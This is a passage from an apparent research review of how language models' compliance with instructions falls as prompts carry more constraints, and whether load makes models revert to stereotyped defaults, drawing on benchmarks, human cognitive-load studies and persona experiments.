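These rates count only essays that met every rule, so they would fall somewhat as rules were added even if the model followed each rule equally well. If failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5 met about 99.4% of its rules when given 10, 98.6% when given 20 and 96.5% when given 40. If it had still met 96.5% when given 80, about nine of its 160 essays would have met every rule, but none did. The success rate per rule therefore seems to have kept falling, even though the added rules, which concerned single words, were easier on average than the five fixed ones. But the essay also became harder to write, because a short text had to fit more required words.

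Eliav's result is compatible with Arize's. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords still misses 50, so it would count as a failure under Eliav's measure. Someone who needs every rule to hold should look at joint success, while someone who wants to know whether a model given a long brief will still write the nurse as a man should look at the compliance rate for that one constraint.

How the rules were presented mattered less than how many there were. Compliance collapsed at 80 rules whether the list was written as bullet points, plain lines, prose or a table. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance in two of the five models, reduced it in two and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. When the list had 40 or more rules and was written as prose or a table, Gemini 3.5 Flash often returned no essay, only the end of what looked like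 an internal check of the rules.

Doing another task at the same time can also reduce compliance. In a 2026 experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov summarises, models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while doing tasks that ranged from answering a simple question to solving a chain of arithmetic problems or retelling a long text. Compliance with the rules fell by 2% to 21%. It fell most for rules about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, and hardly at all for prohibitions. The rules could also reduce performance on the tasks. One model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27% when it had to follow a rule about form.

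### From one constraint to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) provides the most detailed measurement for short lists of instructions. It introduced Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark with 36 types of constraint and 1 to 12 constraints per prompt. A typical prompt with four constraints requires a short essay about renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", never uses the letter "e", and has no word longer than eight letters.

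Vasileva's software discarded sets of constraints that could not all be met at once, about 32% of candidate sets with four constraints and 98% with twelve. Fifteen models answered the remaining prompts, and programs made all 314,108 checks of their answers. The average difficulty of the constraints, measured by how often models met each one alone, did not differ significantly between short and long lists.

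Averaged over all the models, the per-constraint rate for a list of *k* constraints closely followed a simple formula:

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Models met a constraint about 72% of the time when it was given alone, and each added constraint multiplied that rate by 0.922. For eight constraints, this formula gives 72.0% × 0.922^7, or about 41%. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of up to eight constraints, then used it to predict the rates for nine to twelve, with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Individual models differed widely.

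| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Joint success first below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

Part of the decline comes from the limit on output tokens. Some models used so many tokens on reasoning that they ran out before finishing the answer. With a higher limit, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint success fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

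#### Why the average cannot simply be multiplied

When given eight constraints, models met 41% of individual constraints on average and all eight in 5.7% of cases. That is about 70 times the 0.08% (0.41^8) expected if each constraint had an independent 41% chance of being met.

One reason is that the 41% is an average over models with different rates. Two models with rates of 80% and 2% would also average 41%, but the first would meet all eight constraints in about 17% of its answers, so the pair would average more than 8%. Raising each of the fifteen models' rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 contributes three quarters of that.

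The rest must come from differences within each model's results. Some constraints are easier than others, and because some can't appear together, certain sets may contain mostly easy ones. Outcomes within an answer are also linked, since a refusal fails many constraints at once and leaves the successes concentrated in the other answers. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in lists of six. If each constraint had the same independent chance of being met, about 40% of its answers (0.858^6) would have met all six, but at least half did.

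These links are weak for most pairs of constraints. Vasileva measured an average of 0.067 on a coefficient that is 0 when two outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate without much interference between constraints. Elder and colleagues found that conflict between constraints matters. The two results are compatible, though, because Vasileva had removed contradictory sets in advance, a filter that real briefs don't go through.

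### Which constraints survive

Some constraints held up much better than others, including many that models almost never missed when they came alone.

| Constraint | Alone | Average over all lists |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Include a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Write a given number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
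| Form an acrostic | 99% | 50% |
| Write a given number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Vasileva argues that compliance falls more slowly for constraints that need a yes-or-no decision than for those the model must track throughout the answer. A model only has to include "solar" once, but it has to keep count of sentences until the end. To measure this, Vasileva compared the pass rate with a score that gives partial credit. For example, a 48-word answer fails a 50-word target but scores about 0.96. Compliance tended to fall faster for constraints with a larger gap between the two measures, with a correlation of −0.58.

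Avoiding a letter is one exception. It needs attention at every word and has one of the largest gaps, but its pass rate barely fell as instruction lists grew. The rate was stable but low, starting at 47%, and most violations came in the first fifth of the answer.

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory constraints to see which constraint models would drop. When a prompt banned a letter but required a word containing it, models included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. When a prompt banned digits but also demanded numbers, they obeyed the ban in 91% of cases and never met the demand. When asked for sentences that both alternated in length and grew steadily longer, they alternated the lengths in 56% of cases and never produced the growing pattern. Vasileva describes this last result as natural prose beating imposed structure.

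All three winning constraints are closer to what a model would write anyway. Ordinary essays contain common letters, often contain no digits and mix long sentences with short ones. This looks like reversion, but the losing constraints were also harder to meet. The survival ranking also mixes difficulty with distance from the default. An essay that ignored the ban on digits might still pass, just as an image generator can satisfy a stereotype request without using the added word. An easy but unusual request, such as ending an essay about solar power with the word "marmalade", would separate difficulty from distance better than counting sentences does.

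### A capacity measured in rules

Kutomanov (October 2026) uses word-replacement rules, which remove most differences in difficulty between instructions. If a rule replaces "table" with "river" in a meaningless text, each "table" is a separate trial that the model gets right or wrong, so one answer yields many trials. GPT-4o mini was given 642,430 trials in 2,958 requests.

Kutomanov fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of a correct replacement from the number of rules, the length of the text, the position of the word, the position of the rule in the list and the density of replacements. The *instruction capacity* is the number of rules at which that predicted chance is 95%. GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 to 38 rules, or 18 to 19 at full replacement density.

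The drop at full density suggests that load depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. In the writer's brief, "set in Leeds" may need only one mention of the city, while "in the present tense" applies to every sentence.

How many instructions a model can follow also depends on the kind of instruction. In the 2025 keyword test, the same GPT-4o mini included 94% of the words from a list of 10 and 66% from a list of 50, so its limit for 95% compliance was about ten keywords, not 37. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to calibrate a meter for ordinary prompts, but nobody yet knows how many replacement rules would add the same load as a trait such as "brusque".

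### Instructions in realistic tasks

The agent prompts in the benchmark *AGENTIF* (2025) come from real applications and average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model tested in 2025 fully followed fewer than 30% of the prompts.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in a simulation of 35 services, such as email, calendars and payment systems. Some tasks add instructions to depart from default behaviour. For example, an agent that answers an email may also have to send a text message and sign both in a particular way. In November 2026, the best combination of model and agent software, GPT-6 Astra with OpenHands, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts across all kinds of task. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, succeeded in 52.4%.

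In the tasks with added instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts achieved the required outcome but broke an instruction about how to do it. The figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because the task writers kept only tasks that a strong model had failed without help. Yang and colleagues also did not vary the number of instructions, so their results do not show whether a longer list would make such failures more common.

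### What the scores leave out

These benchmarks support the compliance claim, although the number of instructions at which compliance starts to fall varies greatly with the model and the kind of instruction. They provide much less evidence about the replacement claim, because they count failures but seldom record what the model produced instead of the requested feature.

IFScale comes closest because it separates missing words from variants. But a model would usually leave the word "indenture" out of a business report anyway, so an omission could mean that the model dropped the instruction or that it reverted to its usual writing. The nurse's missing boxing is ambiguous in the same way.

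A passed check can be as uninformative as a failed one. Of the answers that met Vasileva's requirement for code blocks, 82% contained empty code blocks. Likewise, a checker that searched the writer's story for "boxing" would accept it even if the word appeared only in a mention of boxing gloves in a locker.

Researchers could learn more from answers like these without running new prompts. When a model misses a required number of paragraphs, they could compare the number it wrote with the number in its essays on the same topic when the prompt doesn't set one. If the wrong counts cluster around the model's usual number, and more tightly as instructions are added, that would suggest reversion. If they scatter above and below the required number, the model more likely miscounted.

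## Telling a forgotten instruction from a pull toward the default

Suppose a model is asked for a story, and the brief specifies only the nurse's sex. The model writes a woman in 99% of stories when asked for one, and a man in 91% when asked for one. With thirty more requirements, the figures fall to 95% and 55%, so the congruence gap grows from 8 percentage points to 40. The longer brief may have strengthened the stereotype, but the figures would be the same if the model had lost the line about the nurse in half of its stories, whichever sex the line named.

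### Losing instructions at random

The *forgetting model* is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that an instruction either works fully or has no effect. Let *q* be the probability that the model keeps the instruction, and *d* the rate at which the requested trait appears when nobody asks for it. The probability of compliance, *P*, is then

P = q + (1 − q)d

The model complies whenever it keeps the instruction. When it loses the instruction, its default still produces the requested trait at rate *d*, which might be 0.9 for a female nurse and 0.1 for a male one.

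| Request | q = 0.9 (short brief) | q = 0.5 (long brief) |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Male nurse | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Congruence gap | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The gap equals (1 − q) × (0.9 − 0.1), so it grows in proportion to the share of instructions the model loses. In this example, the model loses both requests equally often and its default never changes. The losses are hard to see for the female nurse because nine in ten stories written without the instruction have a woman anyway.

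### Weakening every instruction equally

The *weighing model* is also an illustration. It assumes that every instruction has some influence, and that this influence adds to the default on the log-odds scale, as in the formula from Bigelow and colleagues:

log [P / (1 − P)] = b + w

Here *b* is the log odds of the trait when the prompt leaves it open, and *w* is the strength of the instruction's effect. Load weakens that effect without removing it. Let *b* be +2 for a female nurse and −2 for a male one, so that by default the model makes about 88% of nurses women and 12% men.

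| Request | w = 4 (short brief) | w = 2 (long brief) |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Male nurse | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Congruence gap | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Both requests weaken by the same amount, but the request for a man started with a much smaller margin. The default is again the same in both briefs.

Bigelow and colleagues provide evidence that influences can add up in this way. They varied the number of examples in a prompt and also pushed the model toward a behaviour by altering its internal activations. Their formula used both quantities to predict how many examples it would take for one behaviour to overtake another, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossover points. They did not test whether a longer list of instructions reduces the influence of each one, so that part of the weighing model is an assumption.

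### Comparing losses instead of gaps

The congruence gap widens under both models, so it cannot tell them apart. A better measure comes from solving the forgetting formula for *q*:

q = (P − d) / (1 − d)

This is the share of default failures that the request removes. If 12% of stories lack a female nurse when nobody requests one, and 2% do when somebody does, the request removes about 83% of the failures.

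If the model forgets instructions at random, *q* should be the same for both requests at any given load. But in the weighing example with the long brief, *q* is about 0.85 for the female nurse and 0.43 for the male one.

Researchers can also run the check in reverse by subtracting the default's log odds from the log odds of compliance to get *w*. Under the weighing model, *w* should be the same for both requests. In the forgetting example with *q* = 0.5, it is about 0.7 for the female nurse and 2.4 for the male one, as if the unusual request carried more weight. By calculating both quantities, researchers can find evidence against either model.

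An unequal *q* can have other causes. Vasileva's survival ranking shows that some constraints fail sooner than others because they are hard to track, regardless of the default. Testing with the nurse's sex avoids this problem because a man and a woman are equally easy to write. Random forgetting also poorly explains some results, such as Tang's finding that models broke one styling rule in 90% of runs while meeting almost all the ordinary constraints.

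The calculation becomes unreliable when *d* is close to 1. Suppose that 98% of nurses are women by default. A thousand stories written without a request would include about 20 male nurses, and a thousand written with a request for a woman might include 10, which gives a *q* of 0.5. By chance, the second number could easily have been 7 or 13, which would give a *q* of 0.65 or 0.35. The image scenes with the strongest defaults in IMPLICIT-Bench have this problem. Defaults of 80% or 90% are more useful, since they leave enough exceptions to count.

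### A default that changes under load

Load could also change what a model writes when nobody specifies the trait. Given a crowded brief, for instance, the model might write more stock characters and make fewer nurses men. This is the only one of the three explanations in which load strengthens the stereotype itself.

A stronger default can produce the same compliance figures as a weaker instruction. In the weighing model, suppose the instruction keeps its full pull of 4, but the log odds of a male nurse fall from −2 to −4, which lowers the default rate of male nurses from 12% to 2%. Compliance with the request for a man drops from 0.88 to 0.50, as it did when the pull fell from 4 to 2. Researchers who measured the default only with the short brief would wrongly conclude that the instruction had weakened.

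The wording of a request might also strengthen the default. "The nurse must not be a woman" puts the word "woman" into the prompt, and people who try not to think of a white bear sometimes think of it more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activations. Concepts the prompt told the model to suppress were much easier to recover than concepts it never mentioned, but harder to recover than concepts it mentioned without a ban. Banning a concept therefore leaves it active, but does not consistently make it more active than simply mentioning it would.

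*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) measured how strongly a forbidden concept rebounded as models processed more distracting text. In almost all combinations of model and distractor, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the load range. On this evidence, more load does not steadily strengthen a forbidden concept, although the experiment did not involve social stereotypes. Asking for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" avoids the issue of rebound, because neither request forbids a concept.

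### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare prompts that request the default trait, request a contrary trait, or leave the trait open, each at several levels of instruction load. For the nurse, they would request a woman, request a man, or leave the sex unspecified. They would test each version alone, with thirty unrelated requirements, and with filler text of the same length as those requirements that contains no instructions.

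| What load does | Default, measured under load | q | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model lose instructions at random | Unchanged | Falls equally for both requests | Higher for the request against the default |
| Weakens every instruction's pull | Unchanged | Lower for the request against the default | Falls equally for both requests |
| Makes the default more stereotyped | More stereotyped | Lower for the request against the default | Unchanged |

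These predictions hold only if *q* and *w* are calculated from the default at the same load. Load could also have several of these effects at once, in which case the results would not fit any single row.

The experiment would need only 4,500 stories, 500 for each of nine conditions. If the weighing example were correct, 500 stories per condition would estimate the long-brief values of *q* as 0.85 and 0.43, with margins of error of about 0.10 and 0.05. Researchers would have to count separately any story that leaves the nurse's sex unclear, because it fails the request without reverting to the stereotype.

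The nurse's other traits could help tell the two explanations apart. If the model lost the whole line about him, stories in which he became a woman would rarely mention boxing. If the woman still loved boxing, the model had used the line but not followed all of it. Brusqueness comes in degrees, so readers could rate how brusque each nurse is from 0 to 10. Random forgetting would produce two clusters, one of brusque nurses and one of ordinary gentle ones. If the model instead weighed the instruction against its default, the ratings would be more likely to shift toward gentleness as a group.

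No published study appears to have run this full experiment. IMPLICIT-Bench made all three kinds of request but did not vary instruction load. The benchmarks with long lists of instructions did vary load, but they did not measure what models write when an instruction is left out.

### The nearest test: arithmetic and implausible sentences

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) came closest to making this distinction. It tested whether adding a second task makes models interpret sentences according to what usually happens instead of what the sentences state. For example, a model that relies on plausibility will read "The cocktail blended the bartender" and still answer "yes" when asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail.

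Each model answered yes-or-no questions about a sentence under three conditions. In the first, it read the sentence alone. In the second, the sentence had pieces of arithmetic between its words, and the model was told to ignore them. One such sentence began "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In the third, the model read the same mixture but had to solve the arithmetic before answering. The second condition controls for noise because it has the same jumbled text as the third but no second task.

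For each item, Emura and Sugawara subtracted accuracy on implausible sentences from accuracy on plausible ones. They then tested whether the difference was larger with the second task than in the other two conditions.

Three of the seven models shifted further toward plausibility than they did in the noise control. GPT-4o showed this shift in four of the six sentence constructions. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar pattern, but the effect was small because their accuracy stayed near 100% in every condition. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally became less accurate as soon as the text contained arithmetic, and having to solve it made no clear further difference. The jumbled text alone could explain their decline.

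The type of load also mattered. In earlier work that Emura and Sugawara describe, Asami and Sugawara (2024) made sentences longer without adding a second task. Accuracy fell, but the models did not rely more on plausibility.

#### Which sentences the models misread

Of the three models that shifted, GPT-4o often failed on passive sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", and all three had their highest error rates on constructions such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift". Removing the small grammatical words from these sentences leaves a plausible sequence, such as "chef send friend gift".

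A model that had lost the whole sentence would have misread the simpler "The cocktail blended the bartender" just as often. The model seems to have kept the main words but relied less on the grammar, which looks more like weighing cues than forgetting them. A long brief might also weaken the adjective in front of "nurse" while leaving "nurse" with its full effect, though nobody has tested this.

#### Limits of the design

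In the prompt for the second task, the researchers told models to prioritise the arithmetic over the question about the sentence, so some of the decline may come from models following that instruction rather than from a shortage of capacity. The researchers also removed trials in which the model got the arithmetic wrong. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, warns that similar exclusions can bias experiments with people, because those who fail the second task may differ from those who succeed.

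Errors were more common when the correct answer was "no", so a general tendency to answer "yes" may have contributed. That tendency cannot be the whole explanation, because the three models shifted toward plausibility whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

The main gap for the question of reversion is that Emura and Sugawara always gave the models a sentence to read when asking whether the bartender blended the cocktail, so there is no measured default from which to calculate *q*. The defaults they tested also come from knowledge of how the world works, such as that bartenders blend cocktails, and are not social stereotypes like the gentle female nurse.

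#### A wider gap without a stronger default

Emura and Sugawara also ran a small version of the experiment with people. They recruited 33 and kept the 14 who met their accuracy criteria, which was too few for statistical tests.

| | Sentence alone | Arithmetic ignored | Arithmetic solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on plausible sentences | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Accuracy on implausible sentences | 92% | 84% | 75% |
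| Gap, from unrounded figures | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 6.4 points |

The gap more than doubled, which Emura and Sugawara interpret as greater reliance on plausibility. But random forgetting fits these figures about as well. If people keep track of the sentence with probability *q* and otherwise choose the plausible answer at a fixed rate *d*, their error rate is (1 − *q*)*d* on implausible sentences and (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) on plausible ones.

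Adding the two error rates gives the share of sentences that people lost, which rises from 13% to 28% to 43%. Dividing the error rate on implausible sentences by that sum gives *d*, which is 62%, 57% and 58%. By this calculation, people lost more than three times as many sentences under the heaviest load but were no more likely to give the plausible answer when they lost one. A sample of 14 people is too small to rule out either explanation.

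### What load does to stereotyping in people

Psychologists use much the same calculation, called process dissociation, to separate deliberate control from automatic responses. Payne (2005), in *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition*, applied it to a task in which race can affect whether people identify an object as a weapon. Automatic racial bias was more likely to affect the behaviour of people with poor executive control, who are less able to direct their attention and restrain habitual responses. In terms of the forgetting model, the same default *d* has a larger effect when *q* is low.

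A 1991 study by Gilbert and Hixon had a more complicated result than the common summary of this field, which is that people under cognitive load are more likely to rely on stereotypes. Capraro's review, for example, cites the study for that simpler finding. *On the Roles of Stereotype Activation and Application in Diminishing Implicit Bias* (Rivers, Sherman and Rees, 2018) explains the study's result.

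Gilbert and Hixon distinguished *activation*, in which a stereotype comes to mind, from *application*, in which it affects a judgement. Participants encountered an Asian or a white person and completed word fragments that could form either a stereotypical word or an unrelated one. They later rated the person on stereotypical traits. Participants who were busy during the encounter formed fewer stereotypical words, so load hindered activation. Those who were free to think during the encounter but busy when rating the person gave the most stereotyped ratings.

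Rivers and colleagues object that neither task measures a single process. A person might think of a stereotypical word and decide not to write it, and trait ratings depend partly on how strongly the stereotype came to mind. In their own experiments, they estimate both processes from one task. In the first experiment, 90 students judged whether blurred faces looked threatening. Each face appeared shortly after a photograph of a Black or a white man.

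The photographs biased judgements by about 9 percentage points more when the face appeared 150 milliseconds after the photograph's onset than when it appeared 325 milliseconds after. According to the researchers' statistical model, the extra time increased activation of the stereotype but reduced its application. A measure of activation alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that extra time increased the bias.

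#### Whether stereotypes save effort

Another line of research treats stereotypes as a way to save mental effort. *Processing load and memory for stereotype-based information* (Macrae, Hewstone and Griffiths, 1993) found that people tended to remember information that contradicted a stereotype when the task was easy, and information that agreed with it when the task was demanding.

In *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices*, Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen (1994) had people form an impression of someone from a list of traits while listening to a recording about Indonesia. Some participants also received a label for the person, such as "doctor" or "skinhead". Those with a label remembered more of the traits that matched it and did better on a test about Indonesia, perhaps because the stereotype freed some attention for the recording.

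That result may not be reliable. In an undergraduate thesis, *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?*, Henesy (2021) repeated the study with similar materials and found no benefit from labels. One failed replication does not refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to base a theory of language models on that finding.

Busy people may pay more attention to information that contradicts a stereotype. In *Stereotype Efficiency Reconsidered*, Sherman, Lee and colleagues (1998) had 54 students read at their own pace about ten behaviours that matched a stereotype and ten that contradicted it. Giving half of the students a second task shifted their attention toward the contradictory behaviours, though a later experiment found that busy people understood the meaning of the matching ones better. People can therefore notice an unexpected fact without it shaping their overall impression.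 Similarly, a model might repeat the word "brusque" from the brief and still write a nurse who behaves gently.

#### How well the comparison carries over

Unlike a model given the writer's brief, Gilbert and Hixon's participants were not told to defy the stereotype when describing the person, so any correction was their own. The nearest equivalent in a chat model is its default assistant behavior, which later training shaped to hold back some corpus stereotypes. The human results therefore bear more directly on whether load weakens that restraint than on whether it weakens the effect of a request for a male nurse.

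People and language models also differ in their capacity limits. A person who has to remember a string of digits has less working memory left for other things. A language model runs every token through the same layers however many requirements the prompt contains, and the whole prompt stays available to it. Models clearly do worse on long lists of requirements, but that doesn't show that they run short of the same kind of resource as people do.

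The distinction between activation and application is still useful because it matches the two parts of the proposed experiment. Stories written without an instruction about the character's sex show whether load changes the default, and stories written with one show whether load weakens the instruction. Gilbert and Hixon's result suggests that the default could become less stereotyped under load. If instructions also weakened, the two effects could partly cancel, and compliance figures alone would show little change.

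### Whether reasoning reduces implicit bias

If a model produces stereotypes because it lacks the capacity to correct them, letting it reason before it answers should reduce them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested this with a word association task. For example, a model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must assign "Ben" or "Julia" to each. The score is 1 if every assignment follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no overall pattern and −1 if every assignment reverses it.

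Apsel and Jones tested fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs of each per model and condition.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores in two model families and made no significant difference in the other two. The reduction in Claude is more informative than the one in the GPT family, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model, while GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in ways other than reasoning. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so the researchers prompted it to think step by step.

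A second experiment used words that sound neutral but tend to appear near positive or negative words. "Restore" often occurs near words such as "peace", and "cause" near words such as "damage". As expected, models without reasoning linked the first kind with pleasant terms and the second with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce the effect in any model family.

Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from later training, which discourages social stereotypes but not a link between "restore" and "peace". If so, the assistant default overrides the corpus stereotype more effectively when the model reasons. If reasoning simply reduced the influence of all associations from the training text, both kinds should have weakened. The researchers did not examine the reasoning text, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

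#### What the word association task measures

The task may not capture automatic associations. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested people on a version with words from Standard Dutch and from Straattaal, a street variety that mixes several languages. Participants scored 0.84 on average, and many followed the stereotype on every word. The paper suggests that they noticed two kinds of words and two kinds of names and sorted them deliberately. A model might do the same. If so, a lower score with reasoning could mean that the model recognised the task and chose a more balanced answer.

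The results also vary between models. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted a related psychological test and found a consistent asymmetry in only some of the models it examined. It cautions against treating neutral-looking answers as proof that a model is unbiased.

#### When reasoning introduces the stereotype

Reasoning can also lower accuracy on ambiguous questions. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (Luo, Maab and colleagues, 2025) compared three smaller reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size on the social-bias test BBQ. Some BBQ passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is "unknown". On these passages, the reasoning models were less accurate in all three pairs. The largest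 reasoning model scored 91.7%, compared with 98.7% for its counterpart. When the passage did contain the answer, the reasoning models did better in every pair.

In an analysis of wrong answers, human annotators found an unsupported stereotype repeated in 85% of 300 reasoning traces and invented details in 74%. Yet when Luo and colleagues switched off reasoning in two of the models, average accuracy fell by more than 10 points. This drop doesn't show that reasoning is a good defence against stereotypes in general, because models trained to reason may work badly without it.

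BBQ already contains most of the experiment needed to separate forgetting from weighing. Some passages leave the relevant fact open, some state a fact that agrees with the stereotype, and others state one that contradicts it. The difference in accuracy between the last two is a congruence gap for reading, which Luo and colleagues report as a bias score of 1 to 11 points. Researchers could increase the load by adding a second task or a list of formatting rules to each passage, and could measure the default by removing the "unknown" option from the ambiguous ones. They would need harder passages for current models, which already score close to the maximum.

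#### When reasoning strengthens an instruction

Reasoning could also help by strengthening an instruction's effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure payment and a gamble. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B usually picked whichever option had the higher expected value. When a prompt told it to simulate fear, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more. In many of the tasks, prompted emotions had little effect on decisions unless the model reasoned first.

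Fear in this experiment contradicts the model's default, as brusqueness does in the nurse, and reasoning helped the model express it. But the response was too strong. Prompts for mild fear made the model refuse to gamble at all, and softer wording did not reliably moderate the effect. A check for fear alone would count this as full compliance, just as a check for brusqueness alone would accept a nurse portrayed as a thug.

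## Personas with many specified traits

The nurse in the writer's brief has only three traits. Researchers who simulate survey respondents or customers often use far longer descriptions, and some generated profiles contain hundreds of attributes. If each trait has less effect in a long list, these portrayals may start to resemble one another. People usually assume the opposite, that detail makes a simulated person more distinctive, since each trait gives the model more evidence about who the person is.

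### Distances between personas

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* by looking at what happens inside models. They began with personas that had only an age group and a gender, then added an education level, a decision-making style and a background, one at a time.

A model played each persona in turn and answered a fixed set of questions, such as which advertisements it remembers and how it settles disagreements. The researchers recorded the hidden states of the model's final layer, the lists of numbers it uses to predict the next token, and averaged them over all the answers to get one list per persona. They then calculated the straight-line distance between every pair of lists. The mean distance shrank in all six models as traits were added, whereas it should have grown if the traits made the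 personas more distinctive.

| Model | Age and gender | Plus education | Plus decision style | Plus background | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 29% |
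| Llama 3.2 90B, instruction-tuned | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 55% |

The instruction-tuned models contracted more than the base models, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that alignment training amplifies the effect. But the tuned models ended up about where the base models did. They contracted more because they had separated personas more widely when those personas had only an age and a gender. Given only those two traits, a tuned model may portray a young woman and an older man as contrasting types, and further traits may then soften the contrast. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would mean that the shortest personas were the most stereotyped.

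In each tuned model, about 80% of the fall came with the first added trait, education. If the contraction were caused by a load that grows with each trait, the later traits should have had a larger effect.

### What else could shrink the distances

Some contraction would occur even if the model kept every trait. If a persona's list of numbers is the average of one list per trait, and all traits vary equally between personas, then the typical distance between two personas with *k* traits is proportional to 1/√k. Going from two traits to five would shrink that distance by 37%, because √(2/5) is about 0.63.

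Averaging alone could explain why the base models contracted by 23% to 35%, but it can't fully explain the tuned models' results. Averaging would reduce distances by 18% when education is added to age and gender, but the tuned models' distances fell by 44% to 47%.

Shared wording could explain part of the rest. The researchers built each persona by joining stock paragraphs, one for each trait. The paragraphs for a man and a woman differ only in the gendered words, and any two personas with a bachelor's degree contain the same sentences about it. Some paragraphs for different traits also overlap. For example, those for people aged 18 to 24 and for people with a bachelor's degree both mention exposure to diverse ideas. Each added trait therefore adds more text that many personas share, and models tend to continue similar text in similar ways.

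Longer descriptions did not by themselves pull personas together. In a control that described the same traits at different lengths, the mean distance between personas in the tuned Qwen-72B was 14.6 for 15-token descriptions and 15.4 for 2,050-token descriptions. Wording also made little difference. In a second control, three paraphrases of the same personas gave distances of 16.3, 16.3 and 16.8.

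Both controls keep the traits fixed, however, so they don't test the stock text that comes with a new trait. Format also mattered in the length control. Writing the same information as a 12-token data record instead of a 15-token description reduced the distance from 14.6 to 9.9.

A better control would add the same paragraph to every persona, with no information about the persona in it. If that shrank the distances as much as a paragraph about education does, the shared text would explain the shrinkage. The researchers could also describe each persona's education in different words and see whether the distances increased again.

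The choice of traits in a persona may matter as much as their number. Bhattacharyya and colleagues searched for combinations that kept a model's answers close to real people's, and for combinations that did not. In Qwen-72B, personas with good combinations were 15.8 apart on average and those with bad ones 5.9, a difference about as large as the whole contraction from two traits to five. Many of the combinations had only two traits. In one model, for example, political identity worked well with gender but badly with religion.

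### Homogenization and stereotyping

A real contraction could take two forms. In *homogenization*, all personas move toward a common average, so nurses and sergeants become more alike. In *stereotyping*, personas move toward the typical member of their own group, so nurses become more like other nurses but remain different from sergeants. The invented scores below rate three nurses and three sergeants on brusqueness from 0 to 10.

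| | Nurses | Sergeants | Mean distance between people | Variance explained by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6, 9 | 3.6 | 14% |
| Homogenized | 3.7, 4.7, 5.7 | 4.3, 5.3, 6.3 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Stereotyped | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 1.2 | 100% |

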